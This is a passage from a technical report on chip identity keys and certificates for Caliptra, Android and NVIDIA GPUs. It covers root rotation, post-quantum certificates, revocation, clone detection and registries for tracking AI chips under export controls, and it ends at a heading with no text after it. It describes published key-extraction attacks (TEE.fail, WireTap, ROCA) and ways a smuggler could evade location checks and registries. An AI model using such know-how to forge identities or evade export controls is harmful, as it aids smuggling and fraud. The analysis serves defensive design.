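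Verifiers have to keep both roots. As Bayton points out, the April date has passed, and a verifier that has only the old root will reject genuine RKP devices. Google publishes both roots online but advises verifiers against fetching trusted roots automatically at runtime. Someone who tampered with the download could make a verifier trust a false root, so Google recommends a formal process for adding new roots.

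A chip with a permanent factory certificate is in much the same position as an older phone, but replacing a factory CA is still fairly simple. The vendor creates a new CA for future chips, and existing chips keep their certificates from the old one. The vendor can then destroy the old CA's private key so that nobody can steal it, unless the key is still needed to sign revocation lists. Checking old signatures requires only the public key.

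A factory CA's certificate may expire while the chips it certified are still in service. A Caliptra IDevID certificate can be valid until the end of 9999, but a verifier will normally reject it if a CA certificate above it has expired. The root can issue a new certificate for the factory CA's existing public key, even if the vendor has destroyed the private key. The new certificate can be stored outside the chip. NVIDIA's network chips carry the upper three levels of their certificate chain in the software image, where an update can replace them, and other operators can store the certificates on a server.

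Replacing the root key is harder but does not have to involve the chips. The new root can certify the existing product CAs, so the old device certificates also lead to the new root. The old root can also sign a certificate for the new one, which helps verifiers that have not yet added the new root. Both methods work for planned changes, but if a thief has the old root key, verifiers should ignore anything that leads only to that key, including its signature on the new root.

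If someone has stolen a factory CA's key, a new root above it does not help, because genuine and forged device certificates are signed with the same key. The vendor has to certify the chips again, which it can do without changing their keys if it has a reliable record of which public keys came from genuine chips. Each chip or its server must have room for the replacement certificate, which is a problem if the only copy of the CA's signature is in fuses. An operator that registered its own LDevIDs before the theft can keep using them in the meantime.

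### Preparing for quantum computers

A powerful enough quantum computer could calculate a P-384 private key from the public key, and every certificate contains a public key. An attacker could then impersonate any chip in a fleet without touching it, or forge certificates in the CA's name. No publicly known machine can do this today, but chips shipped now may still be in service when one can.

The factory certifies both a P-384 and an ML-DSA-87 key for each Caliptra 2 chip so that the second key doesn't have to be added after the chip ships. If a manufacturer certified only the P-384 key at first, the chip would later have to prove to the CA that the ML-DSA-87 key was its own, normally by signing the request with its P-384 key. The CA could no longer rely on that proof once someone could forge P-384 signatures. Any chip still without a certified ML-DSA-87 key would then have to be authenticated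 in some other way, perhaps by bringing it to a secure facility.

In the factory, the chip can authenticate both requests with the HMAC described earlier, which does not rely on P-384. The existing 512-bit UDS can support both key pairs, because quantum computers are expected to give attackers a much smaller advantage against hashes and random secrets than against elliptic curves.

The main drawback of ML-DSA-87 certificates is their size. Each contains a 2,592-byte public key and the CA's 4,627-byte signature. In a chain of six certificates, the keys and signatures alone take up about 43 kilobytes, compared with just over 1 kilobyte for P-384. A server can handle this easily, but it may be awkward for small controllers with little memory or slow connections.

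If a verifier accepts either of the chip's two certificates, an attacker can choose which scheme to break. Once P-384 is unsafe, verifiers must require ML-DSA. Before then, they can require both, which protects them if researchers find a flaw in ML-DSA. Owners who use field entropy should register both LDevID public keys at the first connection. If they register only the P-384 key, they will have to repeat the secure registration later to add the ML-DSA key.

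Android is at an earlier stage. Its new root uses P-384, and Google plans an ML-DSA key. In March 2026, Google's *Security for the Quantum Era* announced that Android 17 would begin moving attestation certificate chains to quantum-resistant algorithms. Google also plans for RKP to use post-quantum key encapsulation, a method of agreeing on encryption keys.

RKP makes it easy to send phones certificates that use new algorithms, but it does not change the permanent keys they registered in the factory. The Android Open Source Project lists only elliptic-curve schemes for signing RKP requests: Ed25519, P-256 and P-384. A phone could therefore receive an ML-DSA certificate in response to a request that a quantum computer could forge. To protect phones already in use, Google would have to let them register a quantum-resistant key while their elliptic-curve signatures are still trustworthy.

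## How leaked or defective keys are found and revoked

A stolen key keeps working until someone notices the theft and every verifier is updated to reject the key. The issuer usually has to revoke the key's certificate, because these certificates rarely expire soon enough to help. A Caliptra factory certificate, for example, can be valid until the end of 9999.

The cost of revocation to honest owners depends mainly on how many chips a failure exposes:

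| What went wrong | Chips exposed | Known case |
|---|---|---|
| Someone extracted one chip's key | One | Intel server processors, 2025 |
| A key shared by a batch leaked | Every device in the batch | Android phones |
| The key generator was defective | Every chip that used it | Infineon security chips, 2017 |
| Someone stole or misused a CA key | No chip's own key, but verifiers can't tell the CA's genuine chips from forgeries | No public case for a device-identity CA |

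### Keys extracted from single processors

Intel's server processors can run programs in a trusted execution environment, which is meant to protect their data even from the server's operator. Each processor has its own Intel-certified key, which it uses to prove to outsiders that a program is running in this environment. In autumn 2025, two research projects extracted such keys with a cheap device that reads the traffic between the processor and its memory.

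*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses trusted execution environments (TEEs), compares the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks. WireTap, published on 30 September, took less than $1,000 of equipment and less than 45 minutes, but it worked only on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail followed on 28 October and worked on newer servers, at the same cost and in about 15 minutes.

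Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They extracted the key from a fully updated Intel machine with the highest trust status, and could then sign false attestations for computers with no protection. On AMD processors, they recovered signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine, which is less serious than extracting the processor's own attestation key.

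The researchers defeated GPU attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as if it came from their own machine. According to The Hacker News (2025), this would let an attacker run AI workloads without any of the promised protection. The verifier relies on the CPU's attestation to show that the GPU belongs to the same protected system, so a forged CPU attestation removes that assurance. Revoking the GPU's certificate would target the wrong chip, because the stolen key belongs to the CPU.

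A stolen GPU key would be harder to recover from. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, describes the identity key of NVIDIA's H100 as unique and immutable, because the factory burns it into fuses. NVIDIA could revoke the key's certificate but could not give the chip a new key.

Intel (2025) considers physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of its products' defenses. The affected processors are the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6. According to the Ritual employee's essay, AMD takes the same position and plans no firmware update, and Intel cannot fix the memory encryption with an update. An owner can reset an Intel processor to give it a new platform identity. Intel also plans a scheme in which operators sign statements about the processors they control, and a reset would invalidate statements about the old identity. But the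 hardware would remain vulnerable, so a dishonest operator could repeat the theft.

The attack does not directly apply to Caliptra's identity keys. CHIPS Alliance's design confines the UDS and the secrets derived from it to a key vault inside the chip, so they should never appear in traffic to external memory.

### Leaked Android batch keys

Before Android moved to renewable keys, Google supplied attestation keys that manufacturers installed in whole batches of phones. Android's compatibility rules let a manufacturer switch to a new key after every 100,000 units of a model.

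Manufacturers often delivered these keys in files encrypted for one particular device, so a copied file was useless on any other. According to A-SIT Plus, leaks occur when a manufacturer or supplier uses unencrypted test files in real products. Google forbids this but has no practical way to check for it automatically, so it relies partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances.

People trade the leaked keys online. Some buyers want a modified phone to pass as an unmodified one so that payment apps will run on it. Others use the keys to commit fraud. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) reports that attackers use leaked keys to get past online identity checks.

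By November 2024, Google was revoking leaked keys, and TechIssuesToday reported that ordinary owners whose phones relied on one of those keys could lose access to important apps. Google said it was working with manufacturers to update the affected phones. TechIssuesToday did not say how many phones were affected, but if each key served 100,000 phones, revoking ten keys could affect a million.

### A defective key generator

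In October 2017, researchers disclosed that a software library from Infineon, a German chip maker, had been generating weak RSA keys for years. RSA is an older public-key scheme whose security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers used to make a public key. Infineon's library chose its primes from too small a set. The flaw, known as ROCA, affected smart cards and many of the TPMs in personal computers.

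Nemec, Sys and colleagues described a flaw in Infineon's RSA key generation in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017). They estimated that an attacker could calculate a 1,024-bit private key from the public key for less than $100 of computing time, and a 2,048-bit key for $20,000 to $40,000. The attacker did not need access to the chip. Infineon had learned of the flaw in February, which gave it and its customers about eight months to prepare updates.

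Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with affected chips. In early November 2017, it suspended their certificates and let cardholders replace their keys online or at a service point. Computer makers released firmware updates for affected TPMs, but the updates did not repair existing keys, so owners also had to generate new ones.

Weak ROCA keys were easy to find because their public keys had a recognisable pattern. A certificate authority could quickly test the public key in every certificate it had issued, without contacting any devices.

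Caliptra does not use RSA for its identity keys, but the weak random number generator described earlier would give it predictable UDS values. Keys derived from these values would have no visible pattern, and the main warning sign would be two chips with the same public key. A vendor can check for duplicates by comparing each new key with all earlier ones, but finding none doesn't prove that the generator is sound. If the generator supplied only 48 bits of real randomness, there would be an 84 percent chance of no duplicates among ten million chips, but an attacker could still search through all the possible secrets.

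A fault like this would expose the whole product line, and revoking every chip would effectively withdraw the product. Owners could secure their chips again by filling at least two slots of field entropy and registering the new LDevIDs over a secure connection, as long as the new bits came from a different generator.

### A compromised certificate authority

There seems to be no public case of someone stealing or misusing the key of a device-identity CA, although a company might not detect or disclose such an attack. Google's revocation system for Android has a code for CA compromise, but that only shows Google prepared for one.

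In the best-known comparable case, which involved website certificates, an intruder at the Dutch CA DigiNotar issued more than 500 false certificates in July 2011. DigiNotar could not be sure which certificates the intruder had obtained, so browser makers stopped trusting every certificate it had issued, including those of honest customers. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September. A chip vendor without a reliable record of what its CA had signed would also be unable to revoke only the false certificates.

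### Revocation lists

A *certificate revocation list* (CRL) contains the serial numbers of revoked certificates and usually the date of the next edition. The issuer, or someone it has authorised, signs the list. A verifier that has downloaded the list can check chips without a connection.

For a Caliptra certificate, the serial number takes 20 bytes, the revocation date 13, and the markers that separate them 6, which makes 39 bytes per entry. If a vendor revokes 1 percent of ten million chips, the entries take up

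`100,000 × 39 bytes = 3.9 MB`

Adding a reason to each entry would increase the list from 3.9 MB to about 5.3 MB. Caliptra 2 chips have two factory certificates with different serial numbers, so revoking both would double either figure. Even then, a server could easily handle a list that size. If 10,000 verifiers downloaded the 3.9 MB list every day, the vendor would send 39 GB a day, which is also easy to manage.

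The vendor can reduce the traffic by issuing *delta* lists, which contain only the changes since the last full list. If the 100,000 revocations occurred evenly over five years, there would be about 55 a day, adding roughly 2 kilobytes of data. The vendor can also publish a separate list for each issuing CA, so a verifier needs only the lists for the CAs whose chips it checks.

Android uses a simpler system, a single public file that lists every revoked or suspended attestation key. Barnes and Willden (2019), in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*, explain that Google replaced standard revocation lists and online queries with this file because it found them too inflexible. Suspension is temporary, which is useful during an investigation of a suspected leak. Each entry also gives a reason, such as a compromised key or a software flaw. The reason matters because an update can fix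 flawed software but can't make a stolen key secret again.

A verifier can use a revocation list to reject a stolen key only once its own copy includes that key. If the vendor takes two weeks to discover a theft and the verifier updates its list weekly, the thief may be able to use the key for three weeks.

### Online status queries

A verifier can instead check the status of one certificate at a time through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). It sends the certificate's serial number, along with hashes that identify the issuer, and receives a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". NVIDIA runs an OCSP service for its device-identity certificates.

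Under the OCSP standard, a "good" response need only mean that the issuer has not revoked a certificate with that serial number. If an intruder used the CA to certify a fictitious chip, the service might return "good" because nobody had reported the false certificate. A stricter service would check the serial number against a record of the certificates the CA had knowingly issued. NVIDIA does not say which approach it takes.

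The answers also expire. In NVIDIA's example, which concerns a certificate for firmware measurements, not a GPU, the answer is valid for exactly one day. The request has no nonce, so someone could save the answer and present it again until it expires. If NVIDIA revoked a chip's certificate at noon, an answer saved that morning could still let the chip pass until the next morning. A verifier can reject saved answers by putting a nonce in its request and requiring the same nonce in the answer, but it then has to contact the service for every check.

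Reusing answers also has advantages. The server that contains the chip can fetch an answer once a day and send it with the chip's certificates, a practice called *stapling*. The verifier then needs no connection to the vendor, and the vendor doesn't learn who is checking which chip. For ten million chips, the service would have to sign about 116 answers per second.

Verifiers that query the service directly need a rule for when it does not respond. If they accept the chip, an attacker with a revoked chip can pass by blocking the connection. If they reject it, a failure of the vendor's service can stop every machine that needs a successful check. As a compromise, an operator can accept the last good answer for a fixed period, such as a day, and reject the chip after that.

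Attackers could also target the service's own signing key. In NVIDIA's example, that key's certificate lasts three years and is marked so that verifiers don't check whether it has been revoked. A thief with the key could therefore keep answering "good" for revoked certificates from that issuer until the key's certificate expired.

CHIPS Alliance recommends that vendors of Caliptra chips run a certificate status service and put its address in each IDevID certificate. LDevID certificates have no such service, so owners must rely on a list of accepted certificates or on the revocation of an authority above the LDevID. The nearest such authority is the chip's own IDevID. Revoking it would also disable any LDevID the owner created later, unless the owner vouched for the new one independently.

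### Allowlists

An *allowlist* is a list of the chips that a verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects all others. A forger with a stolen CA key can produce a valid certificate for an invented chip, but the verifier will reject the certificate because the chip isn't on the list. An operator can also remove a chip from the list immediately, without waiting for the vendor.

The drawback is that someone has to add every new or replacement chip to the list, and a mistake locks out a genuine machine. Whoever maintains the list can also add false entries, so an outsider has to trust that party as well as the vendor.

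After the TEE.fail results, Chuang and colleagues suggested accepting only processors known to be in physically secure places, and several blockchain projects are working on this. It would stop a stranger from using a key stolen from a processor at home, but not an insider with access to an accepted machine or a thief who had copied its key earlier. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's public forum, Elod points out that someone could steal a key from a second-hand processor months or years before the new owner installs it.

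### Withdrawing a factory CA

Suppose an intruder signs false certificates with a factory CA that has also signed certificates for a million good chips. If the vendor has a complete signing log that the intruder could not alter, it can revoke only the false certificates. Revoking a thousand of them would add 39 kilobytes to a revocation list, and owners of genuine chips would notice nothing.

Without such a log, the vendor has to revoke the whole factory CA. The product CA above it adds the serial number of the factory CA's certificate to its own revocation list. That one entry of about 39 bytes causes verifiers to reject a million genuine chips along with the forgeries, but only if they check the status of every certificate in the chain and not just the chip's own.

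A cut-off date would not make it safe to keep trusting the older chips' certificates, because the intruder can backdate forged certificates.

An HSM making 100 signatures per second would sign new certificates for the million chips in less than three hours. Establishing which public keys belong to genuine chips would take longer if the factory's records were incomplete, and each certificate would then have to reach its chip or server. If one chip in 100 needed a half-hour visit from a technician, the visits would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

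Smaller issuing batches limit the number of chips affected:

| Chips per issuing CA | CAs needed for ten million chips | Genuine chips rejected if one CA is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Splitting chips into batches, each with its own CA, helps most if the factory uses the CAs one after another and destroys each private key when its batch is complete. A factory that makes ten million chips a year produces about 27,000 a day and could use a new CA every day. An intruder who controlled the issuing server for 48 hours would then affect at most three daily batches, or about 82,000 chips, instead of everything the factory had made that year. If all the CA keys stayed active in one HSM, the intruder could use them all, so splitting the chips into batches would achieve little.

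A retired CA can't sign revocation lists once the factory has destroyed its key, so the vendor has to designate another signing key beforehand. The vendor also has to create and certify 365 CAs a year, preferably automatically, and keep their certificates available for as long as the chips are in use. A year's P-384 certificates, at about a kilobyte each, take up less than half a megabyte.

### How copies are noticed

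Signatures made with a copied key are indistinguishable from those made with the original. The usual sign of a copy is one identity appearing in two places. If a chip answers one challenge from Ohio and another from Singapore a minute later, either someone is relaying messages or the key has two holders. Inconsistent firmware reports can also reveal a copy. If a chip reports release 10 in the morning, release 9 at noon and release 10 again in the evening, it may have been downgraded and updated again, but two machines sharing one identity is a more likely explanation.

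This test does not work for shared Android keys, because many phones legitimately use the same key. Google has to look for unusual volumes or patterns of use instead. If each chip has its own key, it is suspicious for even a second device to use that key.

A verifier can make copies easier to detect by giving the chip a random token at each check and asking for it at the next. If a thief's copy passes a check, it gets the new token while the real chip still has the old one, so the real chip fails its next check. The failure does not show which device is genuine. The chip also has to store the token reliably, because a lost token looks like a theft.

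All these methods depend on comparing enough checks. Suppose the real chip answers one check a day, and the verifier raises an alarm if the same identity appears at two sites within ten minutes. A copy that answers every hour has about a one-in-three chance of being caught each day and a 94 percent chance of being caught within a week. A copy that answers once a month, at a random time, has about a 15 percent chance of being caught within a year.

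If different verifiers check the real chip and the copy, neither verifier will notice the copy unless they share their records. Owners may object to sharing because the records reveal where their chips are and when they are in use. There will also never be two answers to compare if a thief has destroyed the original or switched it off, or if the operator is the thief and controls both the original and the copy.

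Experience with Android also suggests that heavy use exposes stolen keys. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that Google often revokes traded keys within days or a couple of weeks once many people are using them. Some sellers claim to offer exclusive keys that last for months or years, but A-SIT Plus advises scepticism. Licel says it detects malicious use two months earlier than Google on average, which would imply that some keys remain usable for at least that long. Licel sells the detection service and gives no data for the figure. Both estimates could still be right, since a key may circulate quietly for weeks before it becomes widely available.

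When a verifier finds a copy, revoking the key also shuts out the real chip, so it is better to suspend the identity first and ask the owner to produce the chip for inspection. If the chip supports field entropy and has enough empty slots, the owner can give it a new LDevID and return it to service, while verifiers permanently reject the old LDevID.

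## What it takes to identify millions of AI chips

Most plans for tracking AI chips rely on a *registry* that lists every chip and its holder, and on regular checks of each chip's location. Some also call for evidence of each chip's firmware and settings. An inspector who does not trust the chip's owner, and may not fully trust its manufacturer, must still be able to verify the identity in the chip.

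### How a location check uses the key

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a proposal from an AI policy research group, combines a central registry with location checks based on signal delays. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the check:

1. A *landmark server*, whose location the inspector knows, sends a signal to the chip.
2. The chip responds with its authenticated identity.
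3. The server measures the delay and calculates how far away the chip could be at most.

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, nothing travels faster, and the signal has to go there and back:

`greatest distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds / 2`

If the answer takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. A server in Kuala Lumpur could then rule out Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A dishonest owner can delay an answer but can't speed it up, so relaying the signal to a chip in another country only makes the chip look further away.

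IAPS considers the method much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports such checks, claims a median error of roughly 60 miles with about a dozen servers, enough to identify the country almost every time. But half of all errors are larger than that, so results near a border need more care.

The location check fails if the key can leave the chip, because a smuggler who extracts the key can use it on an ordinary computer near the landmark server while the chip works somewhere else.

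The time the chip takes to sign also matters, because the server cannot separate it from travel time. If signing takes 20 milliseconds, the greatest possible distance grows by 3,000 kilometres. If the server subtracts the 20 milliseconds, a thief with an extracted key can sign on a faster computer and use the time saved to answer from further away. A better protocol would have the chip return a quick, simple response first and sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

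According to IAPS, a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That estimate does not include adding keys to chips that lack them.

Attested firmware helps because an owner could otherwise replace the code that answers the server. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the original Senate bill would also have had the Commerce Department study tamper prevention and *workload verification* (confirming what a chip computes).

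### What Congress is close to requiring

The main American bill is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. The original version would have required location verification in exported chips within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says it applied to high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

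Later versions give companies more choice. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepts any of these mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic statements by a company with U.S. headquarters that it can account for all the chips and securely controls them;
- location checks with a landmark server;
- other methods that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

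An exporter could therefore comply through audits alone, without ever using the chip's key. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The committee's version, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive.

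The committee's text also limits the requirement to techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. Manufacturers could argue that they therefore need not redesign a chip that has no suitable key.

*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act in November. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed to put it in the final package, with little change to the text, according to people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

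In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement new, untested and potentially unfeasible, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could meet it. He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA has not confirmed his account. Infobae also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found signal-based checks to be the cheapest option.

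### What NVIDIA offers now

NVIDIA developed a service called Fleet Intelligence to monitor the health of GPUs in data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described it as optional, but on 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Customers are to use it to verify the identity and location of their products in U.S. government audits. NVIDIA says it will also continue to inspect customers' sites in person.

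In the identity check NVIDIA describes, a program on the server collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them using certificates that lead back to NVIDIA's root. NVIDIA's attestation service compares the measurements with the expected values and reports a pass or a failure. The check runs daily or on request.

The GPU's signature prevents the operator from inventing an identity, but it does not protect a location reported by other software on the server. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), NVIDIA has not said how it will verify locations during audits or when the requirement begins. If NVIDIA relied on the server's internet address, for example, an operator could fake the location by routing traffic through another country. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that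 NVIDIA has announced no penalties for customers who refuse.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 NVIDIA chips each to Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). The service therefore covers about three times as many chips as either approval allowed.

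### Is signing the bottleneck?

If the industry makes 10 million AI chips a year, with a P-384 and an ML-DSA-87 certificate for each, it needs the same 0.6 signatures per second as the factory in the earlier example. The ML-DSA-87 signatures take up

`10,000,000 × 4,627 bytes = 46 GB`

which fits on an ordinary memory card. If an operator and an independent body also certified both keys on every chip, the total would rise to 60 million signatures a year, or 1.9 per second. Individual factories still have to plan for busy moments, but signing is not the bottleneck.

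Keeping the records correct takes far more work. Suppose 40 million chips are in service, and each year 2 percent of them go to a repair shop, another site or a new owner. Checking each of these 800,000 changes for 15 minutes would take 200,000 hours a year, or about 100 full-time employees. If 10 percent of the changes also required a site visit, travel would probably cost more than all the signing equipment.

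### Which chips in service already have a key

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, including the H100, have a suitable key in their fuses. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) concludes from NVIDIA's patents that only one security processor on the GPU can read the key. According to an NVIDIA presentation, however, a different processor produces the attestation report. The researchers could not determine which is right because only a driver on the host computer is open source.

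Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper GPUs but attests only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Hopper GPUs also have keys, since Intel offers a service that verifies attestations from both the H100, a Hopper GPU, and the Blackwell B200. NVIDIA could therefore probably add Hopper attestation to Fleet Intelligence through software.

Older GPUs are harder to identify. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with Hopper, and neither service lists an earlier generation for attestation. A serial number in an older GPU's fuses would not replace a certified key.

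Less public evidence is available for accelerators from other companies. Even the commitments to use Caliptra don't specify models, so a registry would have to ask each manufacturer about each product.

What can be done for a chip without a certificate depends on its hardware:

| What the chip has | How someone could add an identity | What the identity would prove |
|---|---|---|
| A unique protected secret, but no certificate | Read the public key in a secure room and certify it | This is the chip from that room, unless someone copied the secret earlier |
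| Unused fuses that only protected code can read | Install firmware that fills them with a random secret, then certify the key | The same, provided that the firmware was genuine |
| No protected storage | Generate a key in the server's software | Somebody has a copy of the key |

A chip in the last row cannot gain a reliable identity of its own. Its owner could attach a separate security component, but a smuggler could remove it. Seals, cameras and inspections are the main alternatives until the chip goes out of service.

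Even a certified key may not be secure enough for a registry. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA designed Hopper's protection for cloud customers who distrust the operator. NVIDIA assumed that attackers may have physical access to the GPU, but not that they will open its package and probe the connections inside, which the researchers call highly impractical. The attack may be impractical for someone who wants one customer's data, but a smuggler with 10,000 GPUs has more to gain and could spread the cost of developing it over all of them. If extracting each key then cost $1,000 and left the GPU working, it would add only about 3 percent to the price of a $30,000 GPU.

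### One machine, many identities

A registry also needs to define what counts as one chip. If a rack contains 72 GPUs, each made of two pieces of silicon in one package, the rack has either 72 chips or 144. The package is the more practical unit because a buyer can move it but can't easily split it. A limit on computing power would still have to account for some packages being much more powerful than others.

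Network devices, switch trays and other parts of the rack can have identities too, so an inspector could receive several valid certificate chains from a machine without learning whether it contains the expected GPUs.

This matters most when the key is in a component next to the GPU. A smuggler could leave that component in Malaysia, where it would pass every location check, and ship the GPU to China. A registry of AI chips should therefore accept only keys inside the chips that do the computing.

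To track whole machines, the system builder can sign a list of the public keys of the parts in each one. The inspector sends every part the same nonce and looks for missing or unexpected answers. But the answers do not show that the parts are in the same machine. TEE.fail demonstrated this by using an attestation from a GPU in another computer.

Neighbouring chips could also check on each other. An engineer in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly confirm their neighbours are still there. This is less intrusive than tracking because it shows only that the systems are together, not where they are. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. If one member also passed a location check, the inspector would learn roughly where the others were.

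### Connecting the key to a part and a sale

A useful registry entry contains a hash of the chip's public key, the marking on its package, the current holder, the approved site and any export licence. The chip can prove only that the key is its own, so the rest of the entry depends on people and machines recording it correctly.

When the tester reads a chip's public key and the factory marks its package, somebody has to record that the key and the marking belong together. This first record is the hardest to check later. If the factory mixes up two packages, both chips still have valid certificates, but the registry assigns each chip the other's history. The system builder can catch the mistake by reading the key again and checking it against the record for that marking before a heat sink covers the package.

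For each later sale, the registry could require two signatures:

1. The seller signs a statement that the chip with a certain key is going to a certain buyer and site.
2. On arrival, the buyer sends the chip a nonce, checks the answer and signs a receipt.
3. If no receipt arrives within, say, 30 days, the registry asks the seller where the chip is.

This would catch many ordinary mistakes and thefts, but not a seller and buyer who agree to lie. Location checks and whistleblowers can each expose some of these cases. According to the Office of Senator Warner (2026), the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers for credible information about illegal chip exports.

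A smuggler could hide a large shipment among the honest mistakes in a chip registry, even if the error rate is small. If a registry of 10 million chips has wrong or missing locations for 0.35 percent of them, that is 35,000 chips, as many as the United States approved for G42. The operator should publish the registry's error rate and investigate customers whose records are unusually bad.

### Repair, resale and scrap

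When a technician replaces a faulty GPU, the registry has to record which chip was removed and which was installed. If the manufacturer repairs the faulty chip, it returns to service with the same factory key, possibly at another customer's site. A dishonest operator could report working chips as faulty to explain why they no longer respond. Comparing annual failure rates across operators would help detect this. If most operators report 2 percent and one reports 10 percent, an inspector should ask to see the broken chips.

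Resale is simpler if the buyer and seller both use the registry, but a liquidator selling a bankrupt company's servers may not know that the registry exists. The next owner then has genuine chips with outdated records, and should be able to correct the records by presenting the chips for inspection.

Erasing the secret in a Caliptra chip when it is scrapped is ordinary security practice. This protects the chip's identity from theft but may not stop the chip from computing. It could leave a working accelerator that no inspector can recognise, which is worth more to a smuggler than one with its identity intact. A registry should therefore remove a chip from its records only after someone trustworthy has seen it destroyed.

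Chip designers could instead design chips not to run without a valid identity. This would make scrapped chips useless to smugglers, but a fuse error or a mistaken revocation could stop an honest owner's machine.

### Makers outside a common scheme

A certificate can show that a chip is genuine, but it cannot reveal the existence of other chips that were never registered. A dishonest manufacturer could certify chips it never made or sell chips it never certified. Public certificate logs may help find the invented chips, but finding the unregistered ones requires counting wafers at the foundry and packages at the test site.

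Some manufacturers will also stay outside the scheme. The Chip Security Act covers exports under U.S. rules, so it would not add Chinese accelerators made and sold in China to an American registry. CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese technology company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips. That is a fifth of the annual production in the example above, and even a complete registry of NVIDIA's chips would have included none of them.

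A registry can still be useful for export controls if it covers the most powerful chips and the companies that sell most of them. An international agreement to limit total computing power would need much broader coverage. Its members could keep their own certificate authorities, and inspectors could accept a common list of roots, but the members would also have to let outsiders count chips in their factories.

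### Who should vouch for the chips

Under the Open Compute Project draft on multi-owner certificates, an independent body or a government could certify a chip's key alongside the vendor and the operator:

| Issuer | What an outsider has to trust | What could happen if it cheats or someone coerces it | What multi-owner certificates would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor alone | The vendor's factories, records and certificate authority | It certifies invented chips, sells unregistered ones, or revokes a customer's certificates | The vendor's certificate |
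| Vendor and operator | The vendor to identify the chip, and the operator to report who holds it and where | Together, they can invent a chip or hide its transfer | One certificate from each |
| Independent body | Its inspectors and its own certificate authority | It approves chips it never saw, or delays a manufacturer's shipments | An extra certificate, if the device has room and the owner allows it |
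| Government | Its agencies, and the policies of future governments | It invents chips, shuts out some owners or tracks them | An extra certificate from each government that wants to issue one |

The effect of extra certificates depends on how many the verifier requires. Suppose there are three issuers. Each has a 1 percent chance of certifying a false chip and a separate 1 percent chance of wrongly refusing a genuine one, and their failures are independent:

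| Certificates the verifier requires | Chance that the false chip passes | Chance that the genuine chip fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Any two | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring certificates from two of the three issuers protects against one corrupt issuer without letting any single issuer block a chip. The chip presents one chosen certificate with each attestation, so the verifier would have to make two requests or get the second certificate elsewhere. The verifier would also have to confirm that both certificates belong to the same chip, which is easiest if the issuers certify the same key. The issuers would need to agree on how to withdraw a certificate.

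The figures are too optimistic if the issuers depend on each other. If the operator and the independent body both rely on the vendor's certificate to recognise a new chip, a thief with the vendor's key could get both to certify a chip that does not exist. An extra signature adds protection only if its issuer has seen evidence that the vendor could not have faked.

After the vendor publishes its list of certified keys, an independent body could choose some at random and ask to see the chips, to check that they exist. If 1 percent of the keys belong to invented chips, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only 50 keys out of 10 million are false, the inspectors would need a sample of about 600,000 for the same chance. Sampling can therefore deter large-scale fraud by a vendor, but it is unlikely to find a few dozen false identities.

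The best arrangement for export controls probably combines a vendor certificate, a record from the operator, and an independent body that inspects factories and samples chips. A government could check the results without its own signing key. Foreign customers might accept this more readily than certificates from the U.S. government, although they would still have to trust an American vendor.

### Objections to tracking

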